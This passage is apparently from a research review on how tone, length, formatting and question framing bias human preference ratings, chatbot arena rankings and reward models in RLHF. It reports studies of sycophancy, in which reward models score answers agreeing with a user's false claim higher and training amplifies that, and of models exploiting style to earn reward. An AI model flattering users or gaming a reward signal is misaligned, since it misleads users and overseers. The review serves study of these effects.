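*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that tone can hide mistakes. The researchers had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. For some answers, hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative, to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic, or to use complex or simple language. The other answers had no such instruction. Raters recruited online then marked the errors in each answer,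 and the researchers carefully checked 300 answers themselves.

| Tone of the answers | Raters reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported factual errors at more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, but at only about a tenth of it for assertive ones. The instructions asked raters to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but many presumably didn't. Complexity mattered much less. Raters reported factual errors in 5.1% of the simple answers and 4.4% of the complex ones.

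The researchers' own figures are rough. Their 300 answers covered five conditions, with at most 60 in each, so the assertive answers may not really have contained more errors than the cautious ones. The instructions also changed more than tone, so the experiment is not a clean substitution test. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model in the cautious condition replied that it knew little about the subject and described ordinary gin instead. Checking each group of answers separately partly corrects for these differences, but the errors in the assertive answers may also have been harder to spot.

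A separate group of raters scored overall quality from 1 to 5. They scored assertive and complex answers slightly higher than answers written without a tone instruction, and they scored cautious answers lowest. In an earlier part of the study, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score far more than a factual error did.

Asking raters about accuracy separately may not solve the problem. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that the same model had written for a different request. These answers were irrelevant but no more likely to be false, yet raters reported more factual errors in them, apparently because a bad first impression affected their other judgments.

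### Planted flaws and rewritten answers

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, controlled the errors in the answers by introducing them deliberately. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then edited the results by hand. Each version was about 50 or 100 words long, and some contained factual or language mistakes. One with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. The raters were 377 online workers and 20 people with at least a master's degree, whom the researchers called experts.

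The study reports Elo ratings, which come from chess. They follow the Bradley–Terry rule on a different scale, with about 174 Elo points to one point of reward. Online workers gave the long answers with major errors 1,025 and the short correct ones 970, so the false answer would win about 58% of the time. Experts gave the long answers 892 and the short ones 1,029, so the correct answer would win about 69% of the time. The experts' ratings are less certain because they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

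Length affects substance as well as style here, because a 50-word answer has room for less advice. Comparing answers of equal length better isolates the effect of errors. Online workers rated the long correct answers 1,091, only 66 points above the long answers with major errors. That gap corresponds to choosing the correct answer about 59% of the time, even though some of the errors were absurd.

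Tone matters less when raters can easily check an answer. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), people marked answers as right or wrong with the correct answer in front of them. Their accuracy was almost the same whether the answers contained words expressing doubt (87.0%) or not (87.3%). Raters who compare moral advice don't have a correct answer to check against.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a substitution test on general quality. It covers length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 pairs of answers for each. To make each pair, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. Both answers in the pair were therefore rewrites, and they differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair.

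On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions, with a correlation of −0.12 between a feature and their choices. They chose the flattering answers about half the time. The exception was lists, which people chose roughly as often as the study's reward models did, at about nine times out of ten for the models.

Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test assertiveness, so these results do not contradict the findings on it. Their rewrites were extreme. In one example, "healthy blood pressure" became "hemodynamic homeostasis", which is more likely to annoy readers than impress them. Participants also had to justify each choice in detail to be paid, so they may have read more carefully than many raters do. Some rewrites changed the substance too, since a vague answer leaves out specific claims.

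Raters may be more receptive to subtler rewriting. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared scientific texts with AI paraphrases. They moderately favoured the paraphrases for clarity and excitement, but preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases.

### Justifying an answer one did not choose

Wu's experiment with swapped answers, described in the first section, suggests that asking raters what swayed them would not work well, because they may not know. Of the 50 participants, 39 did not object to any of their four swaps.

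The justifications that participants wrote on the swapped trials are more revealing:

| What the justification contained | Share of swapped trials |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen answer | 9% |
| Reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fitted the substituted answer | 21% |
| Praise too vague to fit either answer in particular | 35.5% |

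One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The next page instead showed an answer describing Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. But participants clearly defended the substituted answer in only about a fifth of the trials. In another third, they remembered something about their original choice. Nine participants who had never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so some may have noticed it and said nothing. Language models sorted the justifications into these categories, and Wu reports that people then checked the sorting.

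The experiment shows that many raters have a poor grasp of the reasons for their choices, but not that wording caused those choices. The swap took place after participants had chosen, and someone can pick the more accurate answer for a good reason and forget that reason a moment later. Moral opinions may also be easier to remember. In an earlier experiment that Wu cites, researchers reversed participants' stated moral and political attitudes, and participants noticed between a third and a half of the reversals.

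An older study gives better evidence that people can be influenced without noticing. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People favoured the pair on the far right over the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. Likewise, a rater who says "this answer is more accurate" may be mistaken about what prompted the choice, even if the answer is more accurate. Researchers have to vary the wording to test whether it affected the choice.

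### Changing the screen

Labels can change even when the text being judged stays the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 American raters to five versions of a labelling task. All five used the same 3,000 tweets and the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language, and differed only in how the two questions were arranged.

| Arrangement | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
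|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Each tweet: hate speech, then offensive | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Each tweet: offensive, then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Raters who could tick several boxes at once may have stopped after the first that seemed to fit. The single screen also requires the fewest clicks, and Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common arrangement in practice.

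The order of the labels also mattered. When raters went through all the tweets twice, once for each label, they applied the second label less often than raters who started with it. The researchers suggest fatigue as the cause. The moral repetition effect could also contribute, because raters may have been less offended when they saw the same tweets again. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. In a 2022 experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues, raters labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

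Kern and colleagues then trained a separate language model on the labels from each arrangement and tested all the models on a shared set of labels. The screen arrangement had a modest effect on balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it. Balanced accuracy ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language, with the single-screen model lowest, and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. Models did no better on labels from their own arrangement than on labels from the others.

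### Changing the question or the instructions

Raters' labels can change without their values changing. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught all participants the same scoring rules for a delivery game. Each move subtracted a point, a coin added one, and reaching the destination added 50. Participants then compared short stretches of a vehicle's route.

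A rater can sensibly compare routes by the points collected so far or by how good the decisions were. A vehicle that collects a coin while driving away from its destination may rank higher on the first measure but lower on the second. When developers infer a reward from raters' choices, their algorithm assumes one of these measures, so the researchers tried to get people to use that one.

In groups of about 40, showing people the relevant number beside each route moved their choices towards that measure. Training people to calculate the number had a similar effect in groups of ten. When the researchers trained people on one game and collected their preferences on another, training on the simpler measure carried over but training on the harder one did not, possibly because participants were tired.

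The researchers also tested changing only the question. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer?", a second which path had better immediate outcomes, and a third which path reflected better decision-making. With nine people per group, the question about outcomes had a small but statistically significant effect, while the one about decisions did not. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question designed to move people towards one measure significantly moved them towards a different one.

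These questions differ in substance as well as wording, since a good decision can have a bad outcome. The experiment is still relevant to moral labels, because "Which answer is better?" leaves raters to make a similar choice. One rater may pick the answer likely to have the best consequences, and another the answer that shows the most respect for the user. Their labels would then differ even if both raters cared equally about consequences and respect.

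Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that making people follow the assumed measure usually produced a better reward model. But when they trained people to count points, the learned reward led to worse driving, even though the choices fitted the assumption better.

Other experiments changed what raters had in mind. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), researchers led some participants to think a self-driving car was safe and others to think it was unsafe. This significantly affected which of two driving videos they preferred. Hosking and colleagues found that raters who had just checked an answer for specific errors gave more weight to those errors in their overall score. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), the 60 raters who were encouraged to draw on their own experience gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 among 44 others. The first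 group may have recognised harms that the others overlooked, so their higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate.

Some raters are also more consistent than others. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from two feedback datasets, which reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They found that the inconsistency was skewed in particular directions, not purely random. However, removing raters at random would also reverse some close votes, and they did not test whether wording was responsible.

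### How large these effects are

The conversion from the first section makes it possible to compare some of these results with those from moral psychology, at least roughly.

| What changed | Judgment | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved or lives lost | Choice between options in moral cases | 0.22 to 0.50 |
| Native or foreign language | Personal dilemmas | 0.32 |
| Native or foreign language | Everyday moral cases | 0.12 |
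| Arrangement of questions (Kern and colleagues) | Tweet is hate speech | 0.18 |
| Prompt to use experience (*Activating the Annotator*) | Harm rating | 0.4 |
| About 100 or 50 words (Wu and Aji) | Better answer | 0.38 |
| Assertive or cautious tone (Hosking and colleagues) | Answer contains a factual error | 0.67 |

The figure for the arrangement of questions compares the highest and lowest of five groups, so a typical change would have a smaller effect. The figure for experience is estimated from the reported p-value and the group sizes, and could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.8. The last two figures include differences in content. The figure for tone compares only how often raters reported errors. The researchers counted more errors in the assertive answers, so this figure may understate tone's effect on the raters.

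Changes to the labelling procedure thus seem to have about as large an effect as framing and language. The largest figure comes from a factual judgment that raters could have checked but mostly didn't, so we can't assume that assertiveness affects moral judgments as much. People can't look up whether to break a promise, so they might rely more on tone, but they may also have firm views of their own.

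### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published the experiment that would settle the matter, in which raters compare moral answers with the same substance but randomly varied style. The moral psychology experiments changed the description of a case or the language people read it in, while the experiments on AI answers mostly concerned general quality. The moral Turing tests used moral answers but did not vary style and reasons independently.

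Suppose a user asks whether to tell a friend that the friend's partner is cheating. One answer recommends telling and the other recommends staying out of it, each with a fixed list of reasons. An editor writes both in a formal and a casual style, and the software randomly decides which style each answer has. Under the Bradley–Terry rule,

ln(odds of choosing "tell") = p + s × (F₁ − F₂),

where p is the preference for telling when the styles match, and s is the effect of formality. F₁ is 1 if the answer that recommends telling is formal and 0 if it is casual, and F₂ is the same for the other answer.

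If 60% of raters prefer "tell" when the styles match, p is about 0.41. With an s of 0.54, equivalent to a d of 0.3, 72% would choose "tell" when only that answer is formal and 47% when only the other one is, so the majority verdict would depend on which answer is formal. With an s of 0.2, close to the average language effect in everyday moral cases, the figures would be 65% and 55%, and the majority would stay the same. Detecting this smaller effect reliably would take about 400 independent judgments in each of the two mismatched-style groups.

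Formality is a better feature to start with than assertiveness. "You should certainly tell your friend" makes a stronger claim than "you should probably tell your friend", so changing the confidence can change the advice. Unlike Hosking and colleagues, researchers who ran this experiment could not count the errors that raters missed, because there is no agreed list of correct moral answers.

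## What collected feedback shows that raters reward

Public collections of feedback contain far more judgments than the experiments on raters, and many of those judgments come from people asking chatbots their own questions. Analysts look for features that highly rated answers share, because nobody varied the wording of the answers on purpose.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

The usual method is regression, which estimates how much a rating changes with one feature while the other measured features stay constant. Analysts compare only answers to the same prompt, because a question about abortion attracts different answers from a request for a recipe, and some raters are more generous than others. A typical equation is

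rating = c + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + m + p + error.

Here c is a baseline for the conversation, which accounts for the topic and the rater's generosity. Each x is a feature, such as length, and each b is its weight. The term m accounts for which language model wrote the answer, and p accounts for the answer's position on the screen. When raters choose between two answers, analysts add the differences in features to the Bradley–Terry rule in the same way.

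A feature's weight may differ from the effect of changing the wording. Suppose raters give four points for each useful suggestion and don't care about length. If longer answers contain more suggestions, and the analyst has not counted suggestions, the regression will assign length a positive weight. Measuring more features reduces this problem, but only an experiment with altered answers, like those in the previous section, can rule it out.

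### What PRISM participants rewarded

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, applied this method to PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants, who lived in 35 countries, first rated how important seven qualities of AI answers were to them, including factuality, safety and fit with their own values. Each participant then held about six conversations with language models. Up to four of the 21 models answered each opening message, and participants rated every answer from 1 to 100, for a total of 29,347 ratings.

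The researchers measured 12 features of each answer. They designed seven as rough measures of the qualities in the survey, which had not mentioned the other five. The table gives the change in rating for an increase of one standard deviation in a feature, with the standard deviation based on how much answers to the same prompt differed.

| Feature of the answer | Quality it stands for in the survey | Change in rating |
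|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Absence of cut-off or repetitive text | Coherence | +1.58 |
| Similarity to the rater's self-description | Fit with values | +0.83 |
| Phrases introducing other viewpoints | Diversity of views | +0.65 |
| Numbers and capitalised words | Factuality | −0.51 |
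| Positive sentiment | None | +0.19 |
| Praise and validation | None | +0.09 |
| Varied vocabulary | Creativity | −0.07 |
| Words of caution | Safety | +0.05 |

Length had the largest weight. The answering model and screen position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations. Adding the seven survey-based features raised this to 22.6%, and adding the other five instead raised it to 23.1%. Adding all 12 raised it to 25.6%, so most of the variation remained unexplained.

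The researchers measured length more accurately than factuality, so their results don't clearly show that people claim to want facts but reward length. They could count words exactly, but they measured factuality by counting numbers and capitalised words, so an answer full of invented dates would score well. This measure barely predicted how factual participants thought an answer was. Length predicted it better, so some participants may have rewarded long answers because they took length as a sign of information.

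Refusals also differ from helpful answers in content, not just wording, so a rater who marks one down may be judging the lack of help.

After the first turn, participants compared two answers from the same model. The weight on length fell to 1.84 points but stayed clearly positive. Differences in overall quality between models cannot explain the remaining weight, although one of the two answers could still be more complete than the other.

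### Stated priorities and perceived qualities

Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who cared more about a quality also rewarded it more. They found almost no connection with the text measures. For each standard deviation increase in the importance people placed on a quality, the weight on the matching feature rose by an average of 0.09 rating points (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25).

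The result changed when the researchers used other participants' perceptions, averaging how factual, safe or creative those participants had found each language model's chosen answers. People who gave a quality higher priority now gave higher ratings to the models that others considered strong on it, with an average increase of 0.93 points. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the qualities, for example by pairing the importance of safety with perceived creativity, the average was −0.06, so general admiration for the better models cannot explain the increase.

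These participants seemed to reward the qualities they said they valued, as they perceived them, but their perceptions could be wrong. If most people take long answers to be factual, a rater who sincerely wants facts will prefer long answers, and the profile built from other people's perceptions will contain the same mistake.

Participants' written comments suggest that they sometimes wanted longer answers. At least 24% asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, and 7% asked for a shorter one. People whose earlier comments leaned towards shorter answers also gave length less weight in later ratings.

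People differed substantially in how much weight they gave to length. After adjusting for how widely each person spread their ratings, the average weight was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights are normally distributed, about one person in eleven tends to prefer shorter answers. The rest tend to prefer longer ones, so if that preference is a mistake, it is a bias most people share.

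### Conversations about values and controversial topics

PRISM includes 2,447 conversations in which participants discussed their values and 2,428 about controversial topics. Both types are closer to moral judgment than the 3,103 conversations without a set theme. Chen and colleagues estimated how several weights changed between types, but did not publish a full set of weights for each type.

The weight on length was 0.96 points higher in conversations about values than in those without a theme, and 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics. A longer answer on abortion or immigration can cover more positions, and participants tended to credit longer answers with summarising more viewpoints, so some of the extra reward may have been for substance.

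Participants also penalized refusals and disclaimers less on controversial topics, by 1.18 points. Some may have thought it proper for an AI to say that it has no personal opinions. Similarity to the prompt also mattered less on these topics, by 1.43 points. In the conversations about values, neither weight differed reliably from its value in conversations without a theme.

The weight on lists and headings did not change significantly in either type. Raters showed no sign of ignoring presentation when the subject was moral or political. But PRISM's raters scored how good an answer was, not whether its moral position was right.

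### Agreement with the user

Raters can also favor an answer because it agrees with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used a language model to describe how the answers in existing preference pairs differed, then tested which differences predicted people's choices. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors. Sycophancy is a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear.

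Later results suggest that raters give little or no reward for praise itself. Chen and colleagues counted phrases such as "great question" and "you are right", and found that they had almost no weight in the PRISM ratings. In the rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the flattering answer only about half the time. Neither study tested whether raters prefer answers that support their opinions, which an answer can do without compliments.

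The closest measure in PRISM is similarity to the rater's self-description, with a weight of 0.83 points. This measure is crude because an answer can use the same words as a religious participant while disagreeing with them about religion. The weight fell to zero when both answers came from the same model.

An answer that supports the user's view makes a different claim from one that opposes it, so agreement is part of an answer's content rather than a surface feature. Rewarding agreement on a factual question can mean rewarding an error, but on a moral question the rater may be choosing the answer they believe is right, which is the information value learning is meant to collect. To separate the effect of the user's opinion from the rater's own view, researchers could ask raters with known views to judge the same answers twice, once after a neutral question and once after a question in which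 the user states an opinion. Any difference between the two judgments would come from the user's opinion.

### Style control in chatbot arenas

A chatbot arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site converts the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry rule. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added length and formatting to the rule:

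ln(odds that A beats B) = strength of A − strength of B + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + …

Each z is the difference between the two answers' values for one feature, divided by the sum of those values. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 20 tokens, as do answers of 20 and 40, but z is about 0.02 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second. The analysts then put the features on a common scale and estimated each weight g together with the models' strengths. A model that often wins with long answers gets a lower rating than it otherwise would, because the weight on length accounts for part of its success.

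Adjusting Arena's ranking for length and formatting changed it noticeably. The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length mattered far more than formatting. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the adjusted ranking has been Arena's default since May 2025.

Huang and colleagues ran their own arena in October 2026 for ten models that AI agents had trained. In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Some of these models were poor. The lowest-rated one gave answers of fewer than 150 characters about a fifth of the time, so many of the losing answers were probably incomplete as well as short.

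Adjusted estimates from the two rounds vary a good deal:

| Difference between answers | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| List items | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Headers | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Bold text | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

A weight of 0.25 turns an even split into 56 to 44 when the answers differ by one standard deviation, and a weight of 0.39 turns it into 60 to 40. The new estimates come from only 795 and 1,096 votes, and the first-round interval for length includes zero. Long answers also tend to contain more lists and bold text, which makes the effects of length and formatting hard to separate in the regression. Developers should not use the weights from one arena to correct another dataset.

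LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* also adjusted model rankings for emoji and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. LMArena explains that some users jokingly ask a chatbot to insult them and reward it for complying. Tone can therefore be part of what the user requested. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 was among the models that fell after this adjustment. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference".

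Screen position is easier to interpret than length, because appearing on the left does not make an answer better. If the software assigns positions at random, any consistent advantage for one side is a bias. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in May 2026 the site found and corrected a preference for the left-hand answer in comparisons it had inserted into ordinary chats.

### The French government's arena

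France's Ministry of Culture and its digital affairs directorate run compar:IA, an arena for French speakers that opened in October 2024. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 of its decisive votes on French-language conversations. They measured only the text each model had written by the time the user voted.

One standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, with the other measured features and the models' identities held constant. The increase was 8% for length and 17% for variety of vocabulary within short stretches of text. Readability added little, and lists had no significant association. Each effect is small, since 11% higher odds turn an even split into about 53 to 47. Before the researchers controlled for the models' identities, the figure for bold text was 29%, so much of the raw association arose because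 the more popular models used more bold text.

Voters also seem to care about presentation in two areas relevant to moral questions, politics and advice. In an analysis of formatting alone, bold text was associated with 64% higher odds of winning a vote on politics and government, and 39% higher odds on requests for advice, compared with roughly 20% overall. These differences may be partly chance, because both groups are fairly small and the researchers sorted requests for advice by keywords.

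Small effects can still reorder a ranking when many models are close together. With all the features included, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. On the live site in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

Zilinskas and colleagues could not show that the adjusted ranking was more accurate, though it may look more sensible. They compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of ability. Across 38 models, the correlation was 0.72 for the raw votes, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. The differences were not statistically significant, and the comparison did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium. Clear structure may be part of a good answer, so style control may remove some quality along with the bias. The researchers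 recommend publishing both rankings.

compar:IA's staff are frank about the weaknesses of their data. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, warn that voters may favour longer, more confident or more conversational answers, or those with more emojis, even when the information is equally good. Some voters may not read both answers carefully. Speed may also matter, since a slow answer can lose the user's attention. Scale AI's rival arena includes an adjustment for this, according to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*.

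The staff cannot check whether particular groups of users cause these effects, because the site collects no data on age, education or occupation. They also note that people avoid submitting confidential matters to a site that publishes its conversations. Someone with a painful family dilemma is therefore unlikely to ask about it there, and the votes may be poor evidence of how people judge advice on such problems.

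### When length and authorship predict the label

*A Shortcut Audit of Emotion-Description Preference Evaluation* (Yang et al., 2026) found an extreme case in the EmoPrefer dataset, for which people watched a video clip, read two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in it and chose the more accurate one. Yang and colleagues tried to predict 1,625 of these choices without using the video or the words of the descriptions. Their simplest models used only the length of each description and which of seven AI systems had written it.

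| Information available to the model | Score (guessing gives about 50) |
|---|---|
| Length only | 56.1 |
| Authorship only | 65.5 |
| Length and authorship | 65.8 |
| Both descriptions, video frames and sound | 66.8 |

The larger model, trained on the same kind of labels, did almost no better with the video than without it. It wasn't given the systems' names, but each system had a recognisable style, and a simple word-counting program identified the author 99.5% of the time. The labels matched the rule "choose the system that usually wins" in 66% of pairs. In the other pairs, where the person chose against that rule, the trained models still followed it 63% to 80% of the time.

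The researchers then trained a model whose content score could not depend on length or on the authors' win rates. This score predicted the choices about as well as guessing, with 50.5 for a text-only version and 46.2 for one with video.

The people who labelled the clips may still have considered the emotions. Some systems won 79% of their comparisons and others only 32%, and the winners may have described the emotions better. Removing everything associated with a system's win rate would also remove that difference in quality. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their conclusions to the data and models they tested. Most of those models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and a stronger one might recover more from the video. Each label also came from a single person, so some of the missing signal may reflect ordinary disagreement between labellers.

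The figures therefore apply to EmoPrefer and not to preference data in general. But developers can easily use the same method on other sets of moral labels, to test whether length and authorship alone predict the labels as well as a trained model does. If they do, a high score on those labels is poor evidence that the model has understood the moral reasons.

Every pair in EmoPrefer came from two different systems, so authorship was always a possible clue. In PRISM's later turns, both answers came from the same model, which removed that clue. Length still predicted ratings, but so did similarity to the prompt (1.12 points) and coherence (0.83 points).

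## What reward models and AI judges do with partly shallow labels

A preference pair records which answer a rater chose but not why. If raters favour polished answers, a reward model fitted to their choices scores polished answers higher, and training then makes the language model's answers more polished. Developers can replace some raters with AI judges, but AI judges have biases too, and different judges often make the same mistakes.

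### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry rule

An extra term in the Bradley–Terry rule separates the two influences on a rater's choice:

ln(odds of choosing A) = (substance of A − substance of B) + b × (style of A − style of B).

Substance here means how highly raters would rate each answer if both had the same style. Style is the amount of some surface feature, such as formality, and b is the weight raters give it.

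Suppose b is 0.5, answer A is better in substance by one point, and answer B is ahead in style by one point. The log-odds are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so raters choose A 62% of the time, compared with 73% if the styles were equal. If B's style lead grows to two points, raters choose each answer half the time. At three points, the log-odds fall to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and raters choose A only 38% of the time.

Chatbot arenas estimate a style term when they adjust their rankings, but an ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, which in this example would be substance + 0.5 × style. This does limited harm while the answers differ only modestly in style, as they may have when raters compared them. But training changes the answers and can produce much larger differences in style than any the raters saw.

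### Why training exploits the style term

A point of style earns half as much reward as a point of substance, but it may be much easier to produce. A language model that can't work out the correct legal advice can still open with a confident sentence and add headings.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the software keeps the one with the highest score. If style and substance vary independently across the answers, and both follow normal distributions, then on average

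gain in style / gain in substance = b × (spread of style / spread of substance)².

When b is 0.5 and the answers vary equally in style and substance, selection raises style by half a point for every point it raises substance. If the spread in style is three times the spread in substance, that half point becomes 4.5 points. The raters' bias is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from how much the answers vary in style.

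Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the usual form of training, which raises reward while penalising the language model for moving too far from its starting point. They prove that a behaviour becomes more common when it is over-represented among high-reward answers, with the highest rewards counting most. In the simplest case, every answer with the behaviour earns the same reward, and so does every answer without it. Then

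new odds of the behaviour = old odds × exp(k × reward gap),

where k is the strength of the training. Suppose half of a model's answers are formal and formality earns 0.5 points. With k at 1, the formal share rises to 62%, and with k at 4 it rises to 88%. If only 1% of the answers were formal at the start, the stronger training would raise the share to about 7%. Training can therefore amplify a bias in the reward, but the bias has to come from somewhere else, and in a reward model fitted to preferences Shapira and colleagues trace it to the labels.

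They tested the prediction on factual questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The same mathematics applies to any feature that earns reward, including style.

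### Averaging removes noise but not shared bias

As the first section explained, collecting more labels reduces random errors but not a shared bias. If the answer with worse substance has a large enough lead in style, more labels can even make the majority's choice less accurate. The table shows how often a majority of raters would choose A, the answer with better substance, if they decided independently and all gave style the same weight.

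| Number of raters | Equal styles | B ahead in style by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 38% |
| 9 | 93% | 22% |
| 101 | Over 99% | Under 1% |

When B is three points ahead in style, adding raters makes the wrong label more certain. If half the raters liked formality and the other half disliked it just as much, their preferences would largely cancel out.

Errors in real harm ratings may also lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that they considered to mean the same thing. The same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a more technically worded request to manipulate boron levels and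 suppress the automatic shutdown. The rater may not have understood the second request.

The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. If the lower ratings are mistakes, recruiting more raters like these would not correct the average. But the scale could partly explain the pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

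### Swapping labels at random

Wu measured how reward models respond to bad labels by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in a public Anthropic dataset. He then trained two kinds of reward model on the corrupted data, one with 86 million parameters and the other with two billion, both small by current standards. He tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

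The main measure was the reward margin, the average amount by which the chosen answer outscored the rejected one. Swapping about 16% of labels halved the margin for the smaller model, and swapping about 33% halved it for the larger one. Standard accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer scored higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

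The Bradley–Terry rule explains the difference. Suppose 90% of raters prefer one answer, which gives it a reward lead of 2.2. Swapping 30% of the labels lowers the recorded share to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%, and shrinks the lead to about 0.7. The same answer still scores higher, so the pair still counts as correct when accuracy is measured.

A smaller margin can be harmless. Halving every reward would leave the ranking of answers unchanged, and a developer could restore the original scale by doubling the scores. But Wu's models also changed some rankings. The smaller model reversed its ranking of 11% of the test pairs with 10% of labels swapped, and about 20% with 30% swapped.

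The damage depended heavily on which labels were wrong. Wu ran two further tests, each with 30% of the labels swapped. Swapping the pairs with the widest reward margins left most of the signal intact, while swapping the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. In the smaller model, the first swap reversed 23% of rankings and the second reversed 40%. Wu suggests that reward models learn disproportionately from close pairs. This is worrying because style is most likely to decide those pairs. In the earlier example, a one-point lead in style can't outweigh a one-point lead in substance, but it can outweigh a lead of 0.3.

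The reward models also relied more on length as the labels got worse. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. With 50% swapped, the labels contained no information about which answer was better, yet longer answers still tended to rank higher (a rank correlation of 0.39). The model could not have learned that ordering from the labels, so it presumably came from the language model on which the reward model was built.

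In a final test, Wu used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. He then scored the chosen answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. A reward model trained with half its labels swapped did no better than picking an answer at random. Its own scores for the chosen answers still rose with the number of candidates, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two. A developer who watched only those scores would see apparent progress.

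Randomly swapping labels poorly imitates a shared bias towards style. When differences between answers are small, random swaps shrink the effects of substance and style by about the same proportion. With 30% of labels swapped, one point of substance adds roughly 0.4 points of reward and one point of style adds 0.2, so two extra points of style still offset one point of substance, as they did before the swaps. A shared bias raises the weight on style relative to substance, and it can do so even when the labels are perfectly consistent.

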